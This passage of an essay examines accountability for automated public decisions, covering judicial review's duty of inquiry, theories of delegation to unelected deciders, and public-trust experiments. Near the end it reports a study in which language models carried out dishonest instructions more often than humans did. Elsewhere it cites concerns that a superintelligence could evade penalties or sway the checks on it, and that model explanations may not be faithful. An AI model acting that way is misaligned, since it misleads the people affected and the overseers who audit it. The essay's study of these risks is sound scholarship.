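English law has another way to bring outcomes into judicial review, which comes from a 1976 dispute about schools. Tameside council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools, which take pupils of all abilities. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils for them before the new school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Education Secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the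 original plan.

The House of Lords held that the order was unlawful. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this Tameside duty applies to officials who act on an AI system's recommendations. They should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and the more they rely on the system, the more they should find out about it. His argument would help people who lose the safeguards of Article 22C because an official had a meaningful part in the decision. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in its advice to local councils, *AI in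 local decision making*, applies the duty to data too. A council that can't explain where key inputs came from, or how good they are, may struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to inform itself.

The duty is not very demanding. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court held that the authority is mainly responsible for deciding what to inquire into and how far. Judges will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig, in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law*, doubts that this test is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq reports that Craig suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk.

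Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate. If an agency relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability may be so central that deciding without it would be irrational. Courts may already adjust the duty of inquiry to the circumstances. Kumar-Banerjee (2026) writes in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* that a recent case suggests the Home Secretary has a more onerous duty in some decisions to detain migrants than people had thought.

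The difference between Huq and Craig would matter to the benefits agency. If the agency never tested its system, it would probably fail even Huq's version, since checking 300 files takes only 150 hours. But if it had a vendor's report that 97% of decisions were correct, and never asked about refusals separately, a court applying the ordinary standard might find it rational to rely on the report. Under Craig's approach, judges could ask whether the testing was good enough for a decision that can leave someone without an income. Craig's view seems right for such decisions, though judges would need a benchmark for the testing, which could be a defined audit standard of the kind Caputo proposes.

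The Tameside duty can require an agency to measure its outcomes, but it sets no standard for which outcomes are acceptable, and stricter review of the agency's inquiries wouldn't change that. An agency that learns that one refusal in ten is wrong and carries on has still met its duty to inform itself. A claimant would then have to argue that no reasonable authority would keep using the system, or that the agency broke some other rule.

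### Two law commissions take up the question

The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions by public bodies in England and Wales. The Commission says judicial review is "not well-suited" to scrutinising such decisions. It observes that public law developed to hold human officials accountable, and that basic questions remain open, such as whether an authority may lawfully use an automated system for a particular statutory function.

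Judicial review suits a dispute about one official's letter much better than a dispute about 20,000 refusals, partly because it usually proceeds without witnesses or disclosure. Sales thinks a claimant may need to see the system's code, and that courts may have to let each side cross-examine the other's experts. Bias may show up only after a system has made many decisions, but a claimant normally has to apply for judicial review within three months.

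The Commission suggested the project's subject in a 2021 consultation, paused work on its programme in 2023, and resumed after the 2024 general election. Parliament received the finished programme in September 2025. The project begins with a scoping phase to identify the main systems in government and the legal barriers they face. A later phase will look for general solutions and work with particular departments. The project could lead to a single legal framework, separate reforms for particular areas, or only a guide to good practice.

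The Law Commission also has an older project on internal reconsideration, which settles far more benefit, immigration and tax disputes than courts and tribunals do. The project aims partly to help agencies learn from the appeals they lose. This could matter more to most claimants than any change to judicial review.

In New Zealand, the Minister of Justice asked for a similar review in April 2026. The Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) put the start at around mid-2026. The review covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Mark Hickford, the Commission's president, said agencies currently deal with legal risks separately, which leads some into poor practice and makes others too cautious to use automation at all.

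### Matching the test to the decision

An outcome test works well when someone can establish the truth and there are many similar cases to sample. The forecasting tournament met both conditions, so its result may not hold where nobody learns who was right. A reasons test is more useful when a decision depends heavily on values, because the reviewer can ask whether the decider considered the right things even if no answer is provably correct. A reasons test also requires that the stated reasons reflect how the system actually decided, or at least that the reviewer can rerun the system.

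Some decisions can't be reviewed well by testing either reasons or outcomes. If a language model decides whether a handful of people have good character, no later fact will show whether it was right, there are too few cases to reveal a pattern, and its stated reasons may not be the real ones. A person should make those decisions and be accountable for them.

The table combines the arguments and evidence above and applies them to the examples. No court or regulator has adopted it, and its ratings are judgements.

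| Decision | Can anyone establish the truth? | Similar cases | Weight of value judgement | Are the stated reasons faithful? | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a benefit because of a recorded wage | Yes, by asking the employer | Many | Low | Yes, if a fixed rule decides and the agency keeps a log | Both: outcomes to find the error rate, reasons to find the cause |
| Choosing claims for a fraud check with an opaque model | Yes, if the agency also checks a random sample | Many | Moderate | Doubtful | Mainly outcomes, with separate results for each group |
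| Detaining a defendant before trial | Only for people who are released | Many | High | Depends on the system | Reasons for each detention; outcomes to test the risk estimates where possible |
| Sharing out a limited hardship fund | No | Some | High | Doubtful if a language model writes them | Reasons from an official, and a check that similar applicants got similar answers |
| An AI agent signing one large contract | Partly, and often late | Few | Low to moderate | Doubtful | Reasons: what the agent was authorised to do and what information it had, checked against its records |
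| Judging whether someone is of good character | No | Few | High | Doubtful if a language model writes them | Neither test is adequate for a machine; a person should decide and give reasons |

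## How does accountability change when decisions pass from politicians to unelected deciders?

Even if a person should decide whether someone is of good character, it matters whether that person has to face voters. Voters can remove the minister in charge of the benefits agency, but not the tribunal judge who hears a claimant's appeal. Judges, central bankers, heads of independent agencies and automated systems are all non-political deciders. Economists and political scientists have long studied when to trust unelected people with power. Much of their reasoning assumes that officials have motives a machine lacks, such as wanting another term or a good reputation.

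Many economists use "accountability" more narrowly than Bovens does, to mean only that an official must stand for re-election. A judge with a job for life is unaccountable in this sense, even though she has to give reasons for her rulings and a higher court can overturn them.

### Why politicians give decisions away

The obvious reason for politicians to delegate decisions is expertise. A parliament can decide that medicines must be safe, but few of its members could judge a drug trial, so it sets up an agency that can. In *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, Mark Thatcher and Alec Stone Sweet (2002) also mention politicians who delegate to make a promise believable or to avoid blame for an unpopular policy.

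A government may have to give up power to make a promise believable. If it promises low inflation, for example, it will be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, because voters feel better off at once and prices rise only later. Firms and unions expect this, so they raise prices and wages in advance. If a central bank sets interest rates and ministers can't overrule it, people have more reason to believe the promise. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone stressed that this works only if politicians really give up control.

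Delegation can also protect politicians from voters. In *Delegation and accountability*, Fox and Jordan model a legislator who can set a policy or leave it to an expert bureaucrat, and they identify conditions in which delegating gives the legislator some plausible deniability. The minister could use the benefits agency this way, by demanding lower spending and then blaming officials for the wrongful refusals.

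Automation may provide expertise, and a minister can blame a computer. But Majone's argument, if extended to machines, suggests that automation makes a promise believable only if something stops the minister from changing the system, because an agency that can install a new version overnight hasn't committed itself to the old one.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for legitimate delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises them as a clear but limited mandate, transparency, and explicit constraints on the independent agency's scope. Tucker also thinks elected politicians should keep the big choices about values and about who gains and who loses. On this view, parliament should decide whether a claimant may earn $400 a week, but an unelected body can check what she earns.

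### The politician and the judge

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Maskin and Tirole compare "politicians", who face re-election, with "judges", who don't. Their "judges" include appointed bureaucrats whose jobs don't depend on what they decide.

In their model, the public faces two successive decisions, each between two actions. One action is popular because voters think it is more likely to be right. The official knows which action is right. With probability π, she wants what voters would want if they knew as much as she does. Otherwise she wants the opposite, and voters can't tell in advance which sort of official they have.

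Suppose π is 0.65. A judge faces no election, so she does what she prefers and is right 65% of the time. A politician who always follows majority opinion is right as often as that opinion is. The judge therefore does better than the politician if majority opinion is right 55% of the time, and worse if it is right 80% of the time.

In the model, a politician panders only while an election lies ahead. If she badly wants another term, she first chooses the popular action, whether or not it is right. Once re-elected, she has no further election to win, so she acts like a judge. If p is the chance that the popular action is right and π is the chance that a judge's decision is right, she makes p + π right decisions on average out of two, compared with 2π for a judge and 2p for a referendum on each decision.

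A politician who cares more about the decision than about her job does what she prefers from the start, so voters can learn from her choice. When majority opinion is right 80% of the time, a politician who makes the popular choice has an 88% chance of sharing the voters' interests, compared with 32% for one who rejects it. Voters therefore re-elect only politicians who made the popular choice, which removes some who would have served them badly.

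The table applies the model's formulas to the example, giving the average number of right decisions out of two.

| Who decides | Majority opinion is right 55% of the time | Majority opinion is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Politician who mainly wants re-election | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| Politician who mainly cares about the decision | 1.32 | 1.44 |
| Voters, by referendum | 1.10 | 1.60 |

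A politician who mainly wants re-election is never the best one to decide a question. If voters know little about it, a judge does better, and if they know a lot, they may as well decide for themselves.

### What changes when voters learn the results

All these figures assume that voters don't find out before the election whether the first decision was right. Suppose instead that they have a 70% chance of finding out, and that staying in office is worth four times as much to the politician as getting her way on the first decision. If voters find out, they re-elect her only if she was right. If they don't, they re-elect her only if she made the popular choice.

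The hardest case is when the politician prefers the popular action and it is wrong. Taking that action is worth 1 to her, plus a 30% chance of keeping an office worth 4, for an expected value of 2.2. The right action gives her a 70% chance of keeping the office, for an expected value of 2.8, so she chooses it despite her preference.

Maskin and Tirole call this forward-looking pandering, because the politician is trying to please voters on election day, when they may know more than they do now. All politicians then get the first decision right, whatever they privately want, and the average rises to 1.65 right decisions out of two, higher than any figure in the table.

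This works only if feedback is fairly reliable. The condition in *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?* (Maskin, 2010) implies that if office is worth four times as much as the decision, forward-looking pandering is the only equilibrium when voters have more than a 62.5% chance of learning the result. With much less feedback, politicians may go back to choosing whatever is popular, or those who don't share the voters' interests may sometimes do the right thing, but only when it is also popular.

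The model gives another reason to audit the benefits agency's outcomes. If voters like toughness and never hear about wrongful refusals, the minister gains support by having the system refuse more people. If an audit office reports before the election that one refusal in ten is wrong, and voters care about the people wrongly refused, she may lose support by it.

Maskin and Tirole point out that measuring an official's performance is useful only if someone can remove the official. Similarly, publishing a machine's error rate is useful only if it influences someone who can change or withdraw the machine. They also tentatively suggest that auditors are usually unelected because an elected auditor might pander too, and so fail to expose an official who does.

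### Technical questions and unpopular minorities

So far we have assumed that the official knows the right answer without effort. If she has to investigate to find it, a judge has more reason to do so than a politician. A politician who discovers that the popular action is wrong may lose her job if she acts on what she found, and she can pander without investigating. Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions may be best left to judges or appointed bureaucrats.

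The model supports giving the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, to elected officials, or possibly to the voters themselves. An official who cares enough about such a decision will resist pandering, and her choice helps voters judge whether to keep her. Voters can't use a judge's choices this way, so the model also supports giving unelected officials less discretion.

Unelected officials do better than politicians when a majority might seriously harm a minority. Suppose that in 70% of cases a popular measure benefits society by 1, but in the other 30% it harms a minority so badly that society has a net loss of 4. If the majority always gets its way, the average result is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. An official who weighed everyone's interests would adopt the measure only when it benefited society overall, for an average of 0.7.

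Real judges may side with one group. If 40% of judges weigh everyone's interests, 30% always side with the majority and 30% always block the measure, the average is 0.13, which is much worse than 0.7 but still better than letting the majority decide every time. People wrongly refused a benefit are usually a small minority of voters, so a minister may have little to gain from protecting them.

Some evidence fits Maskin and Tirole's model, in which elections change what officials do. They cite Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne, who found that people filed more employment-discrimination charges in US states where judges face re-election, and Besley and Stephen Coate, who found lower electricity prices for consumers in states that elect their regulators. Neither result shows which officials decided correctly. Low electricity prices, for example, may please voters this year but leave too little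 money for maintenance.

The model also assumes that officials know what is right. If a judge identified the right action only 90% of the time, she would choose it in 62% of cases instead of 65%.

### Which tasks suit a bureaucrat?

Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) treats both politicians and bureaucrats as accountable, but to different people. Politicians want enough votes to win, while senior bureaucrats, such as central bank governors, want their professional peers to think they are able, partly because that could lead to a good job later. Outsiders see only the result of a policy, which depends on the official's ability, effort and luck.

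When ability varies widely, the bureaucrat's peers can learn a lot about her ability from a good result, so she works harder. The politician works less hard, because whether she wins depends more on how able she turns out to be and less on her effort.

For example, ability might have a variance of v and luck a variance of 1. If effort e has a disutility of e²/2 and the two officials' rewards have equal weight, the bureaucrat's effort is v/(v + 1) and the politician's is about 0.4/√(v + 1).

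| Variance of ability (v) | Bureaucrat's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (a simple task) | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 4 (a difficult task) | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The politician works harder at the simple task and the bureaucrat at the difficult one. Alesina and Tabellini think this fits what governments do. In the UK, politicians choose the inflation target, and the Bank of England has the technically harder job of setting interest rates to meet it.

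Elections give politicians less reason to work hard when they are sharing out money. Suppose three voters each expect that a challenger would give them $30 on average, or $90 in total. A politician in office can keep her majority with only $60, by giving $30 to each of two voters and nothing to the third.

Voters would be better off with a bureaucrat told to divide public money equally, if they could trust her to do it. But politicians have good reason to keep control of the money, because it helps them win elections. Alesina and Tabellini cite a comparison of two Indian commissions that distribute money to the states, which found that the non-political one pursued equity more consistently.

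Alesina and Tabellini (2008) add in a second paper, *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, that politicians are preferable when nobody is sure what society wants and flexibility is valuable, or when the losers from a policy need compensation. Bureaucrats are preferable when short-term thinking is a danger or vested interests have a lot at stake.

Their model applies best at the top of an organisation. They acknowledge that career concerns may matter less at lower levels, where officials have secure jobs and are often promoted by seniority. An official who checks refusals all day may have no professional audience for her work.

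### What is left when the decider is a machine?

Neither model is about machines, so applying them to automated deciders is an inference. A machine has no career or office to protect, so incentives have to work on the people around it. A minister who chooses how readily the system refuses claims can use that choice to pander to voters, without needing any official to agree.

The vendor has a reputation and wants the agency to renew its contract. If the agency renews whenever the system passes an audit, the vendor is much like Alesina and Tabellini's politician, who gains nothing by doing better than she needs to. If the audit standard covers only overall accuracy, the vendor has no reason to reduce wrongful refusals once the system passes. Paying the vendor less when more wrongful refusals are measured would give it a reason to reduce them.

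Some forms of control work better on automated systems than on people. Voters can't tell in advance whether a judge shares their interests, but an agency can test a new system on last year's 100,000 claims before giving it any power. The agency can also rerun a disputed case with one fact changed.

Copying one automated system to many offices is cheap, but it raises the chance that they all make the same mistake. In Maskin and Tirole's model, a judge who serves two terms has a 65% chance of being right both times and a 35% chance of being wrong both times. Two judges chosen separately would both be wrong only about 12% of the time, although the average number of right decisions is the same. Voters who dislike risk should therefore prefer two judges, if replacing a judge costs little. For the same reason, they might not want every benefits office in the country to use one system.

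A government may struggle to withdraw an automated system, even though software has no tenure and no right to a hearing. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, warn that governments may become unable to do without AI as their staff lose the necessary skills. If an official needs half an hour per claim, deciding 100,000 claims takes 50,000 hours, or about 30 people working full time for a year. An agency that no longer employs those people can't simply switch the system off, even if it performs badly.

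AI may also make pandering cheaper. A politician who isn't sure what voters want has to pay for polls, but language models can now summarise thousands of written opinions. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that such summaries should guide decisions, like a compass, and never bind anyone. They stress that people's preferences depend partly on how the question is asked.

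### What should a principal refuse to delegate?

Administrative law offers some limits on delegating decisions. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) asks when people who regulate AI should leave decisions to AI systems. It compares these systems to government agencies, which know more than the legislature that created them and may depart from its purpose.

In American law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide how the agency uses its power, and must speak very clearly to delegate a question of major importance. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. People might decide certain matters themselves, such as the level of risk at which a company must act, or give AI systems detailed instructions and supervise them closely. He would also require AI systems to give their true reasons and consider public comments.

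For the benefits agency, "reduce fraud" would be a poor principle, because the system could follow it by refusing anyone slightly unusual. A much better one is "Refuse people whose current wages exceed the limit, and check any wage record more than 60 days old." In American courts, though, the requirement for such a principle has had little force. The Supreme Court used it to strike down statutes in 1935 and hasn't done so since.

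Caputo calls his analysis preliminary. His demand for true reasons looks hardest to meet at present, since language models' explanations often leave out what changed their answers. He is more hopeful, because researchers may eventually be able to learn more about why an AI system acted than anyone can learn about an official's motives.

### When the principal understands less than the agent

Rost argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", roughly that those who govern and those who are governed think similarly enough to follow each other's reasons. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but with help from economists they can tell whether inflation is on target. They can also question the governor and replace her when her term ends.

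These checks are partly independent. If a central bank publishes little about its reasoning, legislators can still question it. If three independent checks each miss a bad decision 20% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if all three depend on the same understanding, and the overseers lack it, all three could miss the decision up to 20% of the time.

Rost expects that if governments give power to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human institution, overseers won't be able to follow its reasons, judge its answers to their questions, or be sure that it can't evade their penalties. Rost distinguishes this from ordinary secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court let judges consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, though its developer kept the method secret. People could have understood that method if the developer had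 disclosed it.

The benefits agency is far from this situation, because anyone can check a result by phoning an employer. Overseers can often check results that they couldn't produce themselves. Rost replies that a superintelligence might influence the measures people use to check it. That seems possible, but no such system exists.

Rost's framework is also strict. An arrangement must pass all six tests, yet Rost accepts that existing independent institutions don't fully do so. The paper considers a single superintelligence and leaves open whether several could check one another. Its most useful point for present systems is the more modest one that a legislature weakens several of its checks at once when it loses its own experts.

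### Trust and control in a British experiment

If voters feel they have lost control, they may reject automated government even when it works. Wuttke and colleagues tested this on 1,198 people in the UK. Each read three descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare benefits and bail. In some, officials did the work. In others, AI did it and brought advantages such as greater efficiency. Some of the AI descriptions also included a warning that the government might become dependent on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that the AI's workings were hard to assess.

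Without a warning, AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, a moderate effect of 0.36 standard deviations. But it also increased people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.25 standard deviations.

The warnings had much larger effects, of 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations. The sense of lost control averaged 4.14 when officials did the work. It rose to 5.43 with the warnings about dependence and about assessing AI, and to 5.36 with the one about challenging decisions. Trust fell below its level for human officials, and between 66% and 71% of respondents wanted less AI in government.

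Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success," in which governments adopt AI because it works and then lose public support as people notice what they have given up. Their experiment tested how people react to reading about these problems, so it doesn't show how opinion changes over years. It also didn't include a warning about human officials, who can be hard to challenge too, so some of the effect may come from reading bad news about government in general.

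### Blame and dishonest instructions

Politicians may not escape blame by relying on an algorithm. Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy asked Americans about judges who followed or rejected an algorithm's advice, and found no general shift in blame (*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers*, 2024). However, in an earlier laboratory experiment, Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that people who delegated a decision to a machine escaped punishment more easily than people who delegated it to another person (*Hiding Behind Machines*, 2022).

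In the laboratory study, the machine acted in the person's place, whereas the judges in the other study only took advice and still made the decision. Neither study involved voters choosing whether to re-elect a politician, so we can't tell from them how much a minister could gain by blaming the benefits system.

People may also ask a machine to do things they wouldn't do themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants could earn more by reporting higher die rolls than they had seen. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. When people could give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, without telling it to lie, more than four in five cheated to some extent. People who had to write an explicit rule for the machine were much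 more honest.

Köbis and colleagues also found that language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. The experiment used die rolls and small sums, so it differed greatly from a benefits decision. Still, if a minister asks an official to refuse valid claims, the official might object, resign or talk to a journalist, and no one can count on a machine to do any of these. Auditors should therefore ask to see the goals the minister gave the agency and those the agency gave the vendor, as well as the system's rules.

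### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, and said it would free government contracts from corruption. Under Albania's constitution, only someone eligible to sit in parliament can become a minister, which rules out software. The president's decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister, so he had to answer for it to parliament.

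By Alesina and Tabellini's criteria, procurement suits an unelected decider because the companies that bid for contracts have so much at stake. But a central bank can resist pressure because ministers can't overrule it. The head of government was in charge of Diella, so bidders had little reason to believe that politicians would stay out of the decisions. Even if nobody interferes with a system's decisions, the result can be corrupt if an official writes a specification that only one company can meet.

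### Trump v. Slaughter

The US Supreme Court has given an elected politician, the president, more control over unelected deciders. In 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although a statute limited the grounds for removing her. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had allowed Congress to limit the removal of such officials. On 29 June 2026 it ruled for Trump, and the Chief Justice wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

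In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo reads the decision as an attempt to make government easier to understand. If the President can dismiss agency heads, the public knows whom to hold responsible. Caputo agrees that accountability has eroded, but thinks the Court is restoring it in a way that weakens the government's ability to deal with complicated problems.

A commissioner whom the President can dismiss has a reason to do what the President wants, which may be what is popular. Maskin and Tirole's model suggests that this could improve decisions if voters are well informed or soon learn the results, but is likely to make technical decisions worse.

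Each voter also has only one vote to judge a president on everything from war to benefit refusals. A president in his second term can't run again, although Alesina and Tabellini assume that he still wants his party to win.

*Slaughter* is about officials, so its effect on automated systems must be inferred. If an agency head can switch a system off and the President can dismiss her, he already controls the system. This might not hold if Congress ordered an agency to follow a system's output and barred the President's appointees from changing it. A challenger could then argue that Congress had again put executive power beyond the President's reach.

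Dismissing the head of an agency changes its automated decisions only if her successor can repair or replace the system. Doing either requires staff who understand the system and the work it does. According to Caputo, the federal government is cutting its expert staff just as its agencies adopt more AI.
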